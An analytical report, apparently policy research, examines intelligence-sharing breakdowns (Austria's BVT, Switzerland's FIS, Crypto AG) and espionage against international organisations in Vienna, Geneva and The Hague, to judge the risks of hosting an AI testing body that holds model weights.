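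The supervisory authority filed a criminal complaint in 2025, and the government authorised the investigation, as espionage cases require, Swissinfo's *Federal Council agrees to investigation into alleged Swiss-Russian spying affair* reports. In September 2026, according to Blick, federal prosecutors were still examining whether classified information had gone systematically to Kaspersky and from there to Russian intelligence. They can compel witnesses and seize evidence, but they cannot recover records that the team never made and are unlikely to get help from Moscow, so the case may well end without a clear answer.

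The inquiry also confirmed that repeated reorganisations had damaged trust inside the FIS, and that some of that damage remains. New rules commit the service to encouraging staff to report suspected misconduct. The current reorganisation is due to finish at the end of 2026, and the investigators advise waiting at least a year before evaluating it.

### Crypto AG

In an older affair, the Swiss service knew that a foreign partner was exploiting a company and kept this from its own government. Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to other countries. American and German intelligence secretly owned it together from 1970 until the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, confirms that the firm exported machines with weak encryption. A service with the right technical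 knowledge could break it with realistic effort, while the customer believed the messages were safe.

From autumn 1993, a forerunner of the FIS had reliable information about this. It began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages itself, and later secured that knowledge with American consent. The delegation considered the arrangement legal but held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the firm did.

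After Iran jailed a Crypto AG salesman, the federal police tried in 1994 and 1995 to find out who owned the company, but gave up without an answer. The intelligence service knew but did not tell the political leadership. The first defence minister to learn of this was the one in office when the delegation reported in 2020. The first director of the FIS did not know at the start either, and when he found out some years later, he refused to deal with it. Between 2011 and 2014 the FIS also destroyed files it should have kept on its dealings with foreign services.

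Swiss law still allows a foreign service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if it does so jointly with the FIS. The delegation asked the government to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have in such operations. A Chinese developer sending model weights to Geneva could therefore reasonably object that being made in Switzerland is not enough reason to rely on encryption equipment.

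The delegation assumed that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test them and even influence their design. It concluded that the federal government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. An international testing body cannot follow that advice, because any supplier it chose would be foreign to most of its members. It could instead let each developer inspect the equipment and encrypt the weights with its own keys before sending them.

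## How partner services restrict intelligence sharing, and what the host loses

A domestic intelligence service learns much of what it knows about foreign spies from partner services, which can stop sharing without saying so. Several European services reportedly did this to Austria from 2018, and two services threatened to stop sharing with Switzerland in 2020. Austria remained a member of the main European forum for at least the first year and kept exchanging information on terrorism. It was more likely to lose information about spies, which is what a country hosting AI model weights would need most.

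### How services share secrets

Most sharing takes place between two services that trust each other. Suppose a partner has a source inside country A's intelligence agency, who reports that A is paying a technician at a UN body in Vienna. Perhaps ten people in A's agency know about the technician. If the Austrians arrest the technician a week after getting the name, A will look for the leak among those ten. Before sharing the name, the partner has to trust the Austrians to act carefully and be sure that nobody in Vienna will sell the warning to A.

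Services try to limit this risk through originator control, also called the third-party rule. The recipient may not use information or pass it on without the supplying service's consent. Germany's interior ministry has cited the rule when refusing to answer MPs' questions about intelligence cooperation, according to *Secret documents European domestic intelligence services networking worldwide* (2020). The German parliament's research service pointed out that the ministry could ask the supplier for clearance, but the ministry hadn't done so once in recent years.

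Originator control depends on the recipient keeping a promise, which its own law may prevent. The BVT was part of the police, and its director, Peter Gridling, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2019 that it had to report criminal matters to prosecutors, so a partner's tip could end up in a court file. The transcript, the Austrian Parliament's *Kommuniqué des Untersuchungsausschusses über die politische Einflussnahme auf das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2019), also records his complaint that criminal procedure protected the secrets of lawyers and psychotherapists better than those of foreign states. The government announced in November 2020 that it would separate police work from intelligence, partly to keep partners' information out of criminal cases, according to Electrospaces' *Leaked report reveals security risks at the Austrian security service BVT* (2019), a blog article with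 later updates.

Services also share intelligence in groups such as the Berne Club, which brings together the heads of about 30 domestic services from the EU states, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The club began around 1970 with nine members. It has no secretariat, and members share only what they choose to. In 2001 it set up the Counter Terrorism Group, whose members regularly exchange information on incidents and discuss what to do next (*How European secret services organise themselves in groups and clubs*, 2018). Since 2016 the group has run a shared database and a real-time information system in The Hague, where the Dutch service hosts analysts from many members.

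The club has its own computer network, Poseidon. Members use a system called Neptune for messages classified up to "secret", and the Counter Terrorism Group has a database called Phoenix. A secret 2011 document obtained by the Swiss weekly WOZ lists further channels for particular subjects. One, Capriccio, dealt with Islamist terrorism and included the CIA, the FBI, two Israeli services and agencies from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Another, Rile, covered right-wing and left-wing extremism. Separate channels presumably make it easier to exclude a member from one subject while keeping it in the others.

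### Cutting back by degrees

A partner that loses confidence in a service has several options short of breaking off relations. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, and its last two columns are inferences.

| What the partner does | What the host still gets | Would the host notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out details that could identify a source | The warning, without the evidence behind it | Probably not |
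| Refuses to deal with one person | Everything, through somebody else | Yes, because the partner has to say so |
| Stops sharing on one subject, such as Russian espionage | Information on terrorism and crime | Only gradually |
| Sends nothing except warnings of attacks | Enough to prevent some deaths | Probably within months |
| Keeps the host out of working groups, or disconnects it from a network | Whatever single partners send directly | At once |
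| Suspends its membership | Whatever single partners send directly | At once, and the press may hear of it |

In November 2017, American officials reportedly threatened to stay away from a security conference in the Netherlands if Egisto Ott attended.

Partners have good reasons to cut back quietly rather than suspend a member. Suspension is a public insult and hard to reverse, and the host might respond by withholding information of its own. Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, told SRF that cooperation in such cases often continues formally but loses its substance. According to Swissinfo's English version, he said services that no longer trust a partner stop sharing anything of significant value with it.

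The number of messages exchanged will not reveal a cutback of this kind. In September 2018 Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, said in a television interview that the head of the BVT, Gridling, had told him cooperation was unchanged, and cited 900 exchanges a month with other states. Gridling had said publicly in June 2018 that cooperation had become more difficult, and when an MP asked him at the inquiry about Kurz's account, he could not recall discussing the effects of the raid with Kurz in any detail. Both men could have been right, because the BVT could have exchanged 900 routine queries a month about passports and phone numbers even if nobody was sending it anything sensitive.

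### Who cut Austria off, and who says so

Partners had two reasons to worry by the spring of 2018. The Freedom Party (FPÖ) had taken over the interior and defence ministries in December 2017, and its leader, Heinz-Christian Strache, had signed a cooperation agreement in Moscow in December 2016 with United Russia, the party closest to Vladimir Putin. Szyszkowitz (2018) quotes the Russian signatory calling for closer links, including on international security.

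The other reason was the raid on the BVT in February 2018. The searchers took a private hard disk from the agency's IT department. A BVT official said it held Neptune messages from 2013 to 2017 and a copy of the Neptune exchange database from April 2016, according to an Austrian parliamentary question. The CIA, MI5 and Germany's domestic service, the BfV, were among the services that had sent the BVT information through Neptune. If the official was right, partners had learned that street-crime police had carried their messages out of the building, and that someone at the BVT had previously been keeping them on a private disk.

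PRP Channel recounts an August 2018 Washington Post article about Western services withholding sensitive information, and a call for caution from August Hanning, a former head of the BND. Hanning had left the BND in 2005, so his was an informed outsider's opinion. When the parliamentary inquiry opened in September, The Local's *Austria opens probe over domestic intelligence scandal* (2018) described fears that senior officials could pass Western secrets to Moscow.

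It is unclear whether Germany reduced its intelligence sharing with Austria. The Daily Beast's *Nazi Sympathizers Want to Run Europe's Spy Agencies* mentions several reports that Germany had stopped sharing sensitive information, but says none had been officially confirmed. The German interior ministry said in late 2018 that the BfV considered the matter closed and was still cooperating, according to *Secret document Club de Berne criticises member in Austria for possible extremism* (2019). The ministry would probably have said this even if Germany had been sending Austria less.

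The strongest evidence of a specific restriction concerns Finland. Electrospaces reports that on 6 November 2018 an Austrian newspaper published a leaked document showing that the Finnish service did not want to share counterintelligence information with the BVT. Most of the other evidence comes from people's accounts of what foreign services were doing. The document is also about sharing information on spies rather than terrorists.

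The best-known claim came in April 2019, when the opposition MP Peter Pilz said that MI5 and the Dutch service were refusing to cooperate with the BVT, mainly because of the FPÖ's closeness to Moscow. The newspaper Der Standard had already reported reduced contact. Pilz was a fierce critic of the interior minister, Herbert Kickl, and Reuters' *UK, Dutch spy agencies curb intel flow to Austria over Russia ties* (2019) quotes him qualifying his claim with "to my knowledge". The same story reports Gridling's statement that the BVT was not taking part in the Berne Club's working groups at the time, because members were worried about a club memo leaked to an Austrian newspaper. The memo may well have been the Finnish document, though Reuters does not identify it.

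Gridling gave the fullest account in June 2019, to an inquiry where lying could have brought him up to three years in prison. He denied that partners had excluded the BVT from information sharing and said it was still a member of the Berne Club. But when asked, he said relations with partners had never been so difficult in his more than ten years as director.

He also described a secret project that the interior ministry's secretary-general had set up to train intelligence collectors for the BVT, using BVT staff. The secretary-general refused to tell Gridling or his deputy what it involved. When Gridling asked one of his own officers about the project, the officer replied that he would have to report the question to the secretary-general. Any partner service would have had reason to wonder whether Gridling knew who could see the information it shared.

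### The inspection of February 2019

On 13 February 2019 a team from Soteria, the Berne Club's security working group, inspected the BVT. MI5 led the team, and the German, Swiss and Lithuanian services sent experts. The newspaper Österreich published parts of their secret report that November, and the interior minister of the day confirmed that it was genuine. Its 156 observations, recommendations and other comments include these:

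- The BVT had a single internal network, which nobody had approved for classified information and which was connected to the internet.
- Staff could log in from outside without a second proof of identity.
- Staff could bring phones into areas where they handled secret documents, and so could photograph them.
- The BVT repeated its security vetting every three years but had never withdrawn anyone's clearance as a result.
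- Staff did not have to report trips to countries with aggressive intelligence services.
- Two people watched about 100 security cameras on two screens.

The inspectors also criticised the BVT for using Kaspersky software as one of its four antivirus programs. When the Swiss service helped to assess the BVT's personnel security, a partner had already warned it about a leak from its own cyber team to Kaspersky, according to the Swiss service's secret report. The inspectors may not have known about this warning, but it suggests that being trusted to inspect other services is weak evidence of a service's own security.

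The report set conditions for further exchange. The BVT had to disconnect its internal network from the internet, and until it did, sensitive documents from other services could circulate only on paper. The club also wanted a department with the final say on security questions, tighter vetting and a second visit. On the first visit, the BVT had refused to hand over some documents and had kept the inspectors out of the areas where it ran investigations, arguing that staff there did not handle club information.

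Some of the repairs were expensive. Gridling told the inquiry that a workstation shielded against eavesdropping on its electronic emissions would cost about €30,000, not counting the servers. The BVT could not pay for this from its normal budget.

### Excluded, withdrawn or partly cut off?

Accounts differ on Austria's standing in the club after the raid. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported that the BVT withdrew from the club's information sharing and that other members kept withholding information after relations resumed. Gridling says the BVT stayed a member and missed only the working groups. According to some later press accounts, the club excluded Austria and readmitted it in 2022.

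Gridling was in the best position to know. He had an interest in playing down the damage, but he also admitted facts that embarrassed him, and other services could easily have contradicted his claim about membership. RT's version is compatible with his if the BVT first stayed away from some meetings and the other services then preferred to keep it away. But RT is a weak source on this subject because the story suited the Russian government. The accounts of an exclusion could refer to something that happened after June 2019, or they could loosely describe the BVT's absence from the working groups. No published club document settles the question.

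It is reasonably well established that the BVT was still a member in June 2019, that it was missing from the working groups that spring, and that at least one service wanted to keep counterintelligence information from it. Britain and the Netherlands probably sent much less, but this is unconfirmed. Nobody has published figures for how much any service withheld. Press accounts report a return to full participation in 2022, and the date is plausible because the DSN had replaced the BVT in December 2021.

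The accounts also disagree about why partners cut back intelligence sharing. Austria's permissive espionage law, which some later accounts blame, is unlikely to be the main cause. The law had been much the same for decades before 2018, and its definition of espionage was still the same in 2022. It may have added to partners' irritation, but it cannot explain why they reduced sharing when they did or why they later restored it.

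The raid and the FPÖ's ties to Russia fit the timing much better. The two are hard to separate because the party ran the ministry above the BVT at the time of the raid. But the FPÖ left the government in May 2019, and full participation apparently took almost three more years. Something besides the minister must have kept partners away. The inspectors' findings are the obvious candidate, since rebuilding a network and vetting every employee again takes years. Foreign services had also voiced suspicion of individual officers such as Ott since 2017, which probably mattered too.

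### The threat to Switzerland

The two services that threatened the FIS in autumn 2020 made the narrower demand that it remove W., the leader of its cyber team. The threat seems to have worked within weeks, after two years of complaints had failed, though the FIS may have been preparing to act anyway.

There is no public evidence that either service carried out its threat. Freytag von Loringhoven thought relations had probably come under heavy strain without stopping altogether, but he was judging from experience rather than knowledge of the case.

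The Swiss could meet the demand by removing one employee. Gridling had no equivalent option, because he could not remove his minister and no single dismissal would have repaired his network. The Swiss affair also stayed secret for more than four years, so politicians did not need to deny anything during that time. The FIS could lose a partner's confidence again without anyone outside the service hearing of it, including organisations in Geneva.

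### Warnings about attacks

Austria kept receiving information about terrorism. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018* says that law enforcement cooperation with Austria remained strong in the year of the raid. But this assessment concerns police work more than intelligence, and diplomats rarely criticize a friendly country in such reports. In summer 2020 Slovak police told Austria that men from Vienna had tried to buy ammunition in Slovakia. The Austrian authorities did not act on the warning in time, and in November one of the men killed four people in Vienna.

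The best-known warning concerned a plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna in August 2024. The CIA's deputy director, David Cohen, said that month that his agency had given Austria information about the plot. Police arrested the main suspect on 7 August, the day before the first of three concerts, and found bomb-making materials in his flat. The organisers cancelled all three. On 28 May 2026 a court sentenced the man, 21, to 15 years in prison. Hubenko (2026) reports in *Austria* that he had admitted planning the attack. Prosecutors said he had meant to kill fans with knives and a bomb.

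This case shows that the United States would share an urgent warning with the DSN. It is weaker evidence about the years of mistrust, because Austria had reportedly been back in the Berne Club for two years by then. It is also an easy case for sharing. *The Social Ties That Bind*, a study of intelligence cooperation in the EU, traces solidarity between states to indirect reciprocity or enlightened self-interest. Both apply to a threat against a stadium, where many of the fans come from abroad and any service that withheld a warning would face hard questions afterwards.

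A partner service has less reason to pass on a warning about a spy than one about a terrorist attack. It gains little by protecting another country's secrets, it may lose a source, and waiting puts no lives at immediate risk. It might even prefer to let the spy continue and watch. A service can therefore share terrorism warnings freely and still withhold everything it knows about espionage, as the Finnish document suggests for at least one country.

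### Do partners trust the DSN?

Public statements about trust in the DSN come mostly from Austria. State secretary Jörg Leichtfried told the Bundesrat that restored international cooperation had helped to prevent attacks in Austria and abroad. The Austrian Interior Ministry reported that in mid-2026 the DSN's director, Sylvia Mayer, called her service an early-warning system that needs close cooperation at home and abroad. Neither Leichtfried's statement nor Mayer's shows what foreign services think of the DSN.

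Joint operations are better evidence of trust. In November 2025 the DSN uncovered a Hamas-linked weapons cache in Vienna after investigations coordinated with other countries, according to Vindobona's *Joerg Leichtfried*, a page of news items about the state secretary. Foreign services would be unlikely to coordinate such a case with an agency they expected to leak, but this case, too, concerned terrorism. The government has also expelled more Russian diplomats recently, and the DSN has publicly criticised Russia's interception station. Both should please Western partners, but it is unknown how much those partners tell the DSN about Russian agents.

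### What a host of an AI testing body would lose

No public case shows that a theft happened because a partner withheld a warning. A host that does not receive a warning usually cannot know that one existed. The rest of this section is therefore inference, based on how intelligence sharing works, about an international body in Vienna or Geneva that holds the weights of advanced AI models.

The worst loss would be the warning that a foreign service has targeted the testing body. Only somebody with access to that service, through a source or intercepted messages, is likely to learn this early. Without the warning, the host would have to detect the operation on its own, perhaps by following an intelligence officer to a meeting with a technician. With dozens of suspected officers to watch, it would miss many such meetings. Discovering the theft late would be of little use, because the copied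 weights would still work after the host arrested the thief.

Vetting would become less reliable too. A testing body would probably hire engineers who had lived in several countries, and use contractors with foreign owners. The host's records would cover only their time in Austria or Switzerland, so it would have to ask partner services about the rest. A partner that no longer trusts the host can reply that it knows nothing, and the host cannot tell whether that is true. The host might then clear someone whom other services already suspect, and the testing body might rely too heavily on the clearance. The host may have no right to vet staff of an international organisation, so an informal warning from a partner could be the only check on them.

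The host also loses what partners know about how attackers work. A service that has investigated a break-in at a laboratory elsewhere may have the malware, the addresses of the servers behind it and the cover story the recruiters used. If the service shared these, the host could look for the same signs at the testing body. This information is easier to replace than the other kinds, because security companies sell some of it and AI developers have their own records of attacks. But these companies and developers would seldom know a recruiter's name or how the recruiter approached a technician.

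A partner could also bypass the host. American agencies might warn an American developer directly that someone was trying to steal its model, and the developer could withdraw the weights within hours. This would help the testing body less, since it might never learn why the model had been withdrawn, and it wouldn't help a developer whose own government was unaware of the threat. Neither the developer nor the testing body could put the technician under surveillance or arrest anyone, so the host would eventually have to know.

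Even if a partner fully trusted the host service, its warning might not reach the people guarding the weights, because under originator control the DSN or the FIS would need the partner's consent before telling the testing body. The partner might hesitate to share a secret about country A with an organisation that employs A's citizens and answers partly to A's government. The host could ask permission to tell one named security officer, or to pass on an instruction, such as to suspend a certain account, without giving the reason. Agreeing on this procedure before the first model arrived would be sensible, because there might be only an afternoon to act after a warning.

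## Spying on international organisations in neutral cities and in The Hague

Since 2012, hackers have broken into computers at the IAEA, the OSCE, the UN and the Red Cross in Vienna and Geneva. They seem to have worked mostly from a distance, and the host state seldom did much to find them. The best-documented case of a host stopping an operation against an international organisation comes from The Hague, where partner services played a large part.

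### A car park in The Hague

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, was dealing with two matters of obvious interest to Russia. According to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*, it was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal and was due to examine a chemical attack in Syria.

Four GRU officers flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with the antenna hidden under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence, the MIVD, stepped in on 13 April, according to the defence ministry's press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

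This was a close-access operation, which requires someone to be physically near the target. Wi-Fi passes through walls, so a receiver in a car park can pick up much of what a laptop inside the building sends. An attacker can also imitate the building's network and may capture a password if someone's phone connects to it.

The GRU generally tried hacking remotely, which was easier, before it sent a team. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* summarises an indictment of seven officers, including these four. According to the indictment, teams travelled when hackers in Russia had failed to get passwords, or had got into accounts that didn't give them what they wanted. Once a team was inside a network, it passed the access to colleagues in Russia.

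The Dutch put the four men on a plane to Moscow the same day, and the men left their equipment behind. No public account mentions the team in the car obtaining any OPCW data. According to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, the MIVD's director, Onno Eichelsheim, said the Netherlands had not immediately prosecuted the men because it considered the operation a military matter rather than a police matter. A prosecution might have been possible, since a diplomatic passport doesn't by itself give immunity in a country that has not accredited its holder.

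The attribution is unusually firm. The Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reports that the Dutch caught the men with equipment that was running, a laptop and a receipt for a taxi from GRU headquarters to a Moscow airport. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to Dutch News' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). No court has tried the American charges, so they remain allegations.

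### The same officers in Lausanne

Two of the four had already carried out a similar operation successfully in Switzerland. According to the indictment, they travelled to Lausanne on 18 September 2016, when the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference there. By about the next day they had broken into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting the conference and used it to get into the laptop of a senior official from Canada's anti-doping agency. Other officers then used the official's login details to enter the agency's network in Canada. Data on the equipment seized in The Hague confirmed that it had connected to the hotel's Wi-Fi on those dates.

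Swiss prosecutors opened a case in March 2017, long after the information had been taken, and identified two suspects with the help of the FIS, according to SBS's *Swiss investigate alleged Russian cyber attack on World Anti-Doping Agency*.

In 2018 the four officers planned to go on from The Hague to Spiez, near Bern, where a Swiss laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. This time the FIS was involved beforehand. Swissinfo's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the FIS had worked with its Dutch and British partners to stop an illegal action against critical Swiss infrastructure. The first press reports mentioned only two agents and dated their expulsion to March, but presumably concerned the same operation. The alleged leak by the FIS's own cyber team also involved Russian agents in The Hague that March.

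The GRU used the same method and some of the same men in Lausanne and The Hague, so the two operations are about as close to a fair comparison as the public record offers. But the results could differ for reasons other than the host country's counterintelligence. The Lausanne team needed only a day or so, at a hotel that nobody had much reason to guard. In 2016 there may have been no warning for any service to share, whereas by April 2018, a month after the Skripal poisoning, British intelligence was probably watching the GRU much more closely.

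### What the Dutch had

The Dutch civilian service and British counterparts supported the MIVD, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Dutch and British officers were already trailing the Russians, but neither government has explained who noticed them first. Without a tip, four men with Russian diplomatic passports would hardly stand out in a city full of embassies, and a service cannot follow every such visitor.

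A host that partners distrust might never get such a tip. The Dutch operation came only six weeks after the raid on the BVT. If a GRU team had been heading to Vienna that April, a partner that knew might have hesitated to warn the BVT. This is an inference, and the partner could have warned Austria's military intelligence service instead.

The Dutch government was also willing to act. In March 2018 it joined other countries in expelling Russian diplomats over the Skripal poisoning, while Austria and Switzerland did not. In October it took the unusual step of publishing the names of the four officers. Defence minister Ank Bijleveld told parliament that exposure would hamper their future operations abroad. Her letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), also describes a host country's particular responsibility to let international organisations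 work freely and safely.

It is less clear how much the Dutch told the OPCW. Officials briefed its director-general on 4 October, the day of the public announcement, according to OPCW (2018). If that was the first briefing, the OPCW's security staff went almost six months without knowing about the car.

One success isn't evidence of how many operations the Dutch missed, because governments rarely announce the operations they miss and may not know of them. The expulsion didn't end the attacks on the OPCW. According to the UK government, GRU hackers in Russia also targeted the OPCW's computers in April, and in May they sent its employees emails that appeared to come from the Swiss authorities.

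In 2022 the Dutch civilian intelligence service announced that it had stopped a GRU officer posing as a Brazilian from taking up an internship at the International Criminal Court, which is also in The Hague. But in 2023 hackers got into the court's computers, in what the court called an attack for the purpose of espionage. In June 2025 the court reported another sophisticated attack, which it said it had contained. The Dutch services seem to be good at catching spies who come in person, but being in The Hague has not given the court much protection against hackers abroad.

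### Malware at the Iran talks

In early spring 2015 Kaspersky found malware in its own systems and named it Duqu 2.0, according to Euronews (2015). It then looked for other victims and found three hotels that had hosted talks between Iran and six world powers over Iran's nuclear programme. Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels* (2015) reports that the attackers infected two of the hotels two to three weeks before the negotiators arrived, and the third in 2014. They evidently knew the venues in advance. Kaspersky did not name the hotels, and nobody has established publicly what the attackers learned.

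Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation on 6 May and seized computer equipment in Geneva six days later, according to The Local, about a month before Kaspersky's announcement. They acted on evidence from the FIS, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities investigate cyberattack at nuclear talks*. The origin of that evidence is not public. Kaspersky may have supplied it, since the FIS's cyber team began working closely with the company that year, but it could equally have come from a partner service or the team's own work.

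The investigators found espionage malware on a significant number of computers at a Geneva hotel. They could not identify who had installed it, and prosecutors dropped the case, according to SC Magazine's *Swiss investigators drop nuclear talks malware spying case*. Much of the press suspected Israel, which opposed the talks and denied involvement.

Austria investigated the Palais Coburg, the Vienna hotel where much of the negotiating took place. An interior ministry spokesman said in June 2015 that there was no clue to who was responsible. Vienna prosecutors opened two investigations, according to a Guardian report reposted by Shabtab News, but no charges are publicly known.

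Switzerland did reasonably well to find the infection. But the search came more than a month after the negotiators had reached their framework agreement in Lausanne, too late to protect the talks that led to it. Protecting those talks would have required checking the hotel's computers before the delegations arrived.

### Break-ins at the OSCE, the UN and the Red Cross

The OSCE discovered an intrusion in early November 2016. According to an AFP story in The Local, it said the attack had compromised the confidentiality of its network and that it had identified how the attacker got in. DW's *OSCE targeted by cyber attackers* (2016) reports that the OSCE replaced its security systems and passwords. The OSCE did not publish what it had lost.

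Le Monde cited an unnamed Western intelligence source who blamed the cyber attack on the OSCE on APT28, a hacking group that Britain later identified as part of the GRU. The OSCE's spokeswoman said the culprit could not be determined with certainty, according to The Daily Beast's *OSCE suffered major cyber attack* (2016). Russia is a plausible suspect, but the public case against it relies on one anonymous source.

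In July 2019, hackers broke into UN servers in both Geneva and Vienna. PBS's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*, an Associated Press story, describes an internal UN document that counted 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones, nearly all in the two cities. The hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The UN had not installed a fix that had been available for months, according to Aamir in *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year*. The hackers reached the accounts of administrators who control everyone else's access. They also cleared the logs, which made it very hard to tell what they had taken.

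Infosecurity Magazine reports that The New Humanitarian, the news outlet that obtained the document, put the loss at about 400 gigabytes. But the UN Human Rights Office's *Clarification of circumstances surrounding hacking of OHCHR* (2020) says that at that office the hackers reached only software development servers, which held dummy data, and a directory of user names without passwords. Both accounts could be right, because only three of the 42 servers belonged to the office.

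UN staff noticed the intrusion in August, and the UN said it did not have enough information to identify the attackers. Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the document, thought it looked like espionage because the attackers had chosen a small number of machines. He also thought they were not among the best hackers, who edit logs instead of simply clearing them. The UN did not tell its own employees, and Swiss and Austrian authorities do not appear in any published account of the response.

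The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been much more open about its case. ICRC (2022) explains that hackers entered its network on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw that the ICRC had failed to fix in time. They could then pose as legitimate users or administrators, which let them read the data despite its encryption. The servers held names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and their families.

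A security company working for the ICRC detected an anomaly within 70 days of the break-in, after the ICRC had installed better detection software. On 18 January 2022 the ICRC concluded that hackers had been inside its servers. It presumes that they copied the data but has no proof, and to its knowledge nobody has published or sold any of it. The attackers had written code specifically for those servers, so the attack was targeted. The ICRC does not know who they were, and nobody asked for a ransom. A later ICRC statement says it was in close contact with Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre from the outset of the crisis, but this contact began after the break-in.

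### How hosts get left out

Austrian and Swiss services cannot investigate a break-in that nobody reports to them. In 2021 the United Nations Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system from outside, reviewed cybersecurity across the system's organisations. About a third of the organisations said they reported incidents to national police or prosecutors, and few did so routinely. The organisations have no duty to report, and some hesitate because their files are immune from the host country's courts and officials.

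The inspectors also found that the organisations could not reliably tell who had attacked them, and often thought trying was a waste of effort. Eleven organisations confirmed at least one major attack that affected their operations. Some others did not tell the inspectors about attacks that were already public. The inspectors concluded that undetected breaches probably far outnumber reported ones.

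A better host state would therefore have made little difference in many cases unless the organisations also changed their habits. An AI testing body could promise in its headquarters agreement to report certain incidents within hours, in return for the host's promise not to treat a report as permission to search the body's computers.

### How the IAEA protects inspected states' secrets

The IAEA's inspectors see things that governments would rather show nobody, such as the layout of an enrichment plant. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, limits what it can collect and who can see it:

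- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs.
- A state can require inspectors to study particularly sensitive design information on its own premises. The documents stay there, as long as the agency can come back and look again.
- Within the agency, details may go only to the governing board and to staff who need them for their safeguards work.
- A state can refuse to accept a particular inspector.

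A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to more places but lets the state manage the visit, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors do take some things away, including measurements and cloth swipes that pick up traces of nuclear material. The agency replaces the country's name with a code before sending swipes to outside laboratories.

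Keeping data on site protects the state's secrets, but it also lets the state withhold the data from inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped handing over recordings from some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras and kept them in Iran. The following year Iran had cameras removed, and the agency lost its continuous record of the country's centrifuge production.

The known breaches in Vienna were fairly minor until 2025. In 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists, taken from an old server that the IAEA had already shut down, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive nuclear information* reports that Yukiya Amano, then director general, admitted that the agency did not know everything about the incident but was confident that the hackers had not stolen safeguards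 information.

A year later the agency found malware on computers in the common areas of its headquarters. It believed the malware had compromised data from visitors' USB drives, including during two meetings of member states that September, according to a Reuters story in Euro Weekly News (2013). A spokesman said the malware had not affected data from the agency's own network, AFP reported in *UN atomic agency suffers 'malware' attack* (2013). The likely victims were delegates who had plugged a drive into a shared computer, and rules about inspectors would not have protected them.

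A more serious case became public in 2025. In a confidential report of 31 May, the IAEA told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Tehran called the accusation slanderous, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the present director general, Rafael Grossi, said the matter went back several years. The case may be connected with an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Iranian officials had circulated secret IAEA records among themselves between 2004 and 2006.

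The public does not know how Iran got the documents. A hacker, an employee or another country's delegation could have supplied them, and only some of those routes would have involved anyone in Vienna. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports Iran's unproven claim that its own confidential communications with the agency reached Israel.

Restricting what inspectors take away has probably worked better than protecting the agency's own files. Nobody can steal a plant's drawings from an office in Vienna if the drawings never left the plant. But inspectors have to write down their conclusions, and an inspected state badly wants to know what they noticed and what they missed.

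### How much the city mattered

The table compares the main cases. The second column is a judgement from the published accounts.

| Case | Did someone have to be nearby? | Who found it | What the host did | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA contact details, 2012 | Probably not | The hackers published them | Nothing publicly known | A group calling itself Parastoo |
| IAEA visitors' USB drives, 2013 | Unclear | The IAEA | Nothing publicly known | Unknown |
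| Hotels for the Iran talks, 2014–15 | Unclear | Kaspersky, and the FIS in Geneva | Investigated, and the Swiss dropped the case | Unknown |
| Anti-doping conference, Lausanne, 2016 | Yes | Unclear | Identified two suspects afterwards | GRU, on strong evidence |
| OSCE, 2016 | Probably not | Unclear | Nothing publicly known | APT28, according to one anonymous source |
| OPCW, The Hague, 2018 | Yes | Dutch and British services | Stopped it and expelled four officers | GRU, caught in the act |
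| UN in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | No | The UN | Nothing publicly known | Unknown |
| Red Cross, 2021–22 | No | A security company | Gave advice afterwards | Unknown |
| IAEA documents, public in 2025 | Unclear | The IAEA | Nothing publicly known | Iran, which denies it |

The attackers clearly needed to be physically present in only two of the nine cases. The UN and the Red Cross could have prevented two of the others by installing a software fix, which would have worked in any city. An organisation in an allied country is just as exposed to this kind of attack. In 2024 criminals stole personnel and procurement data from the UN Development Programme's servers in Copenhagen, and the programme learned of the theft from a threat intelligence notification (UNDP, 2024). APT28 also still does a great deal remotely. CERT-FR (2025), a report from France's cybersecurity agency, describes the group's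 recent campaigns of emails with links to malicious files.

Still, these cases probably understate the city's importance. Hackers leave traces that a security company can find later, but a technician who photographs a document leaves few or none. Interception also leaves little or no trace, and no organisation has publicly reported a loss through the Russian antennas in Vienna.

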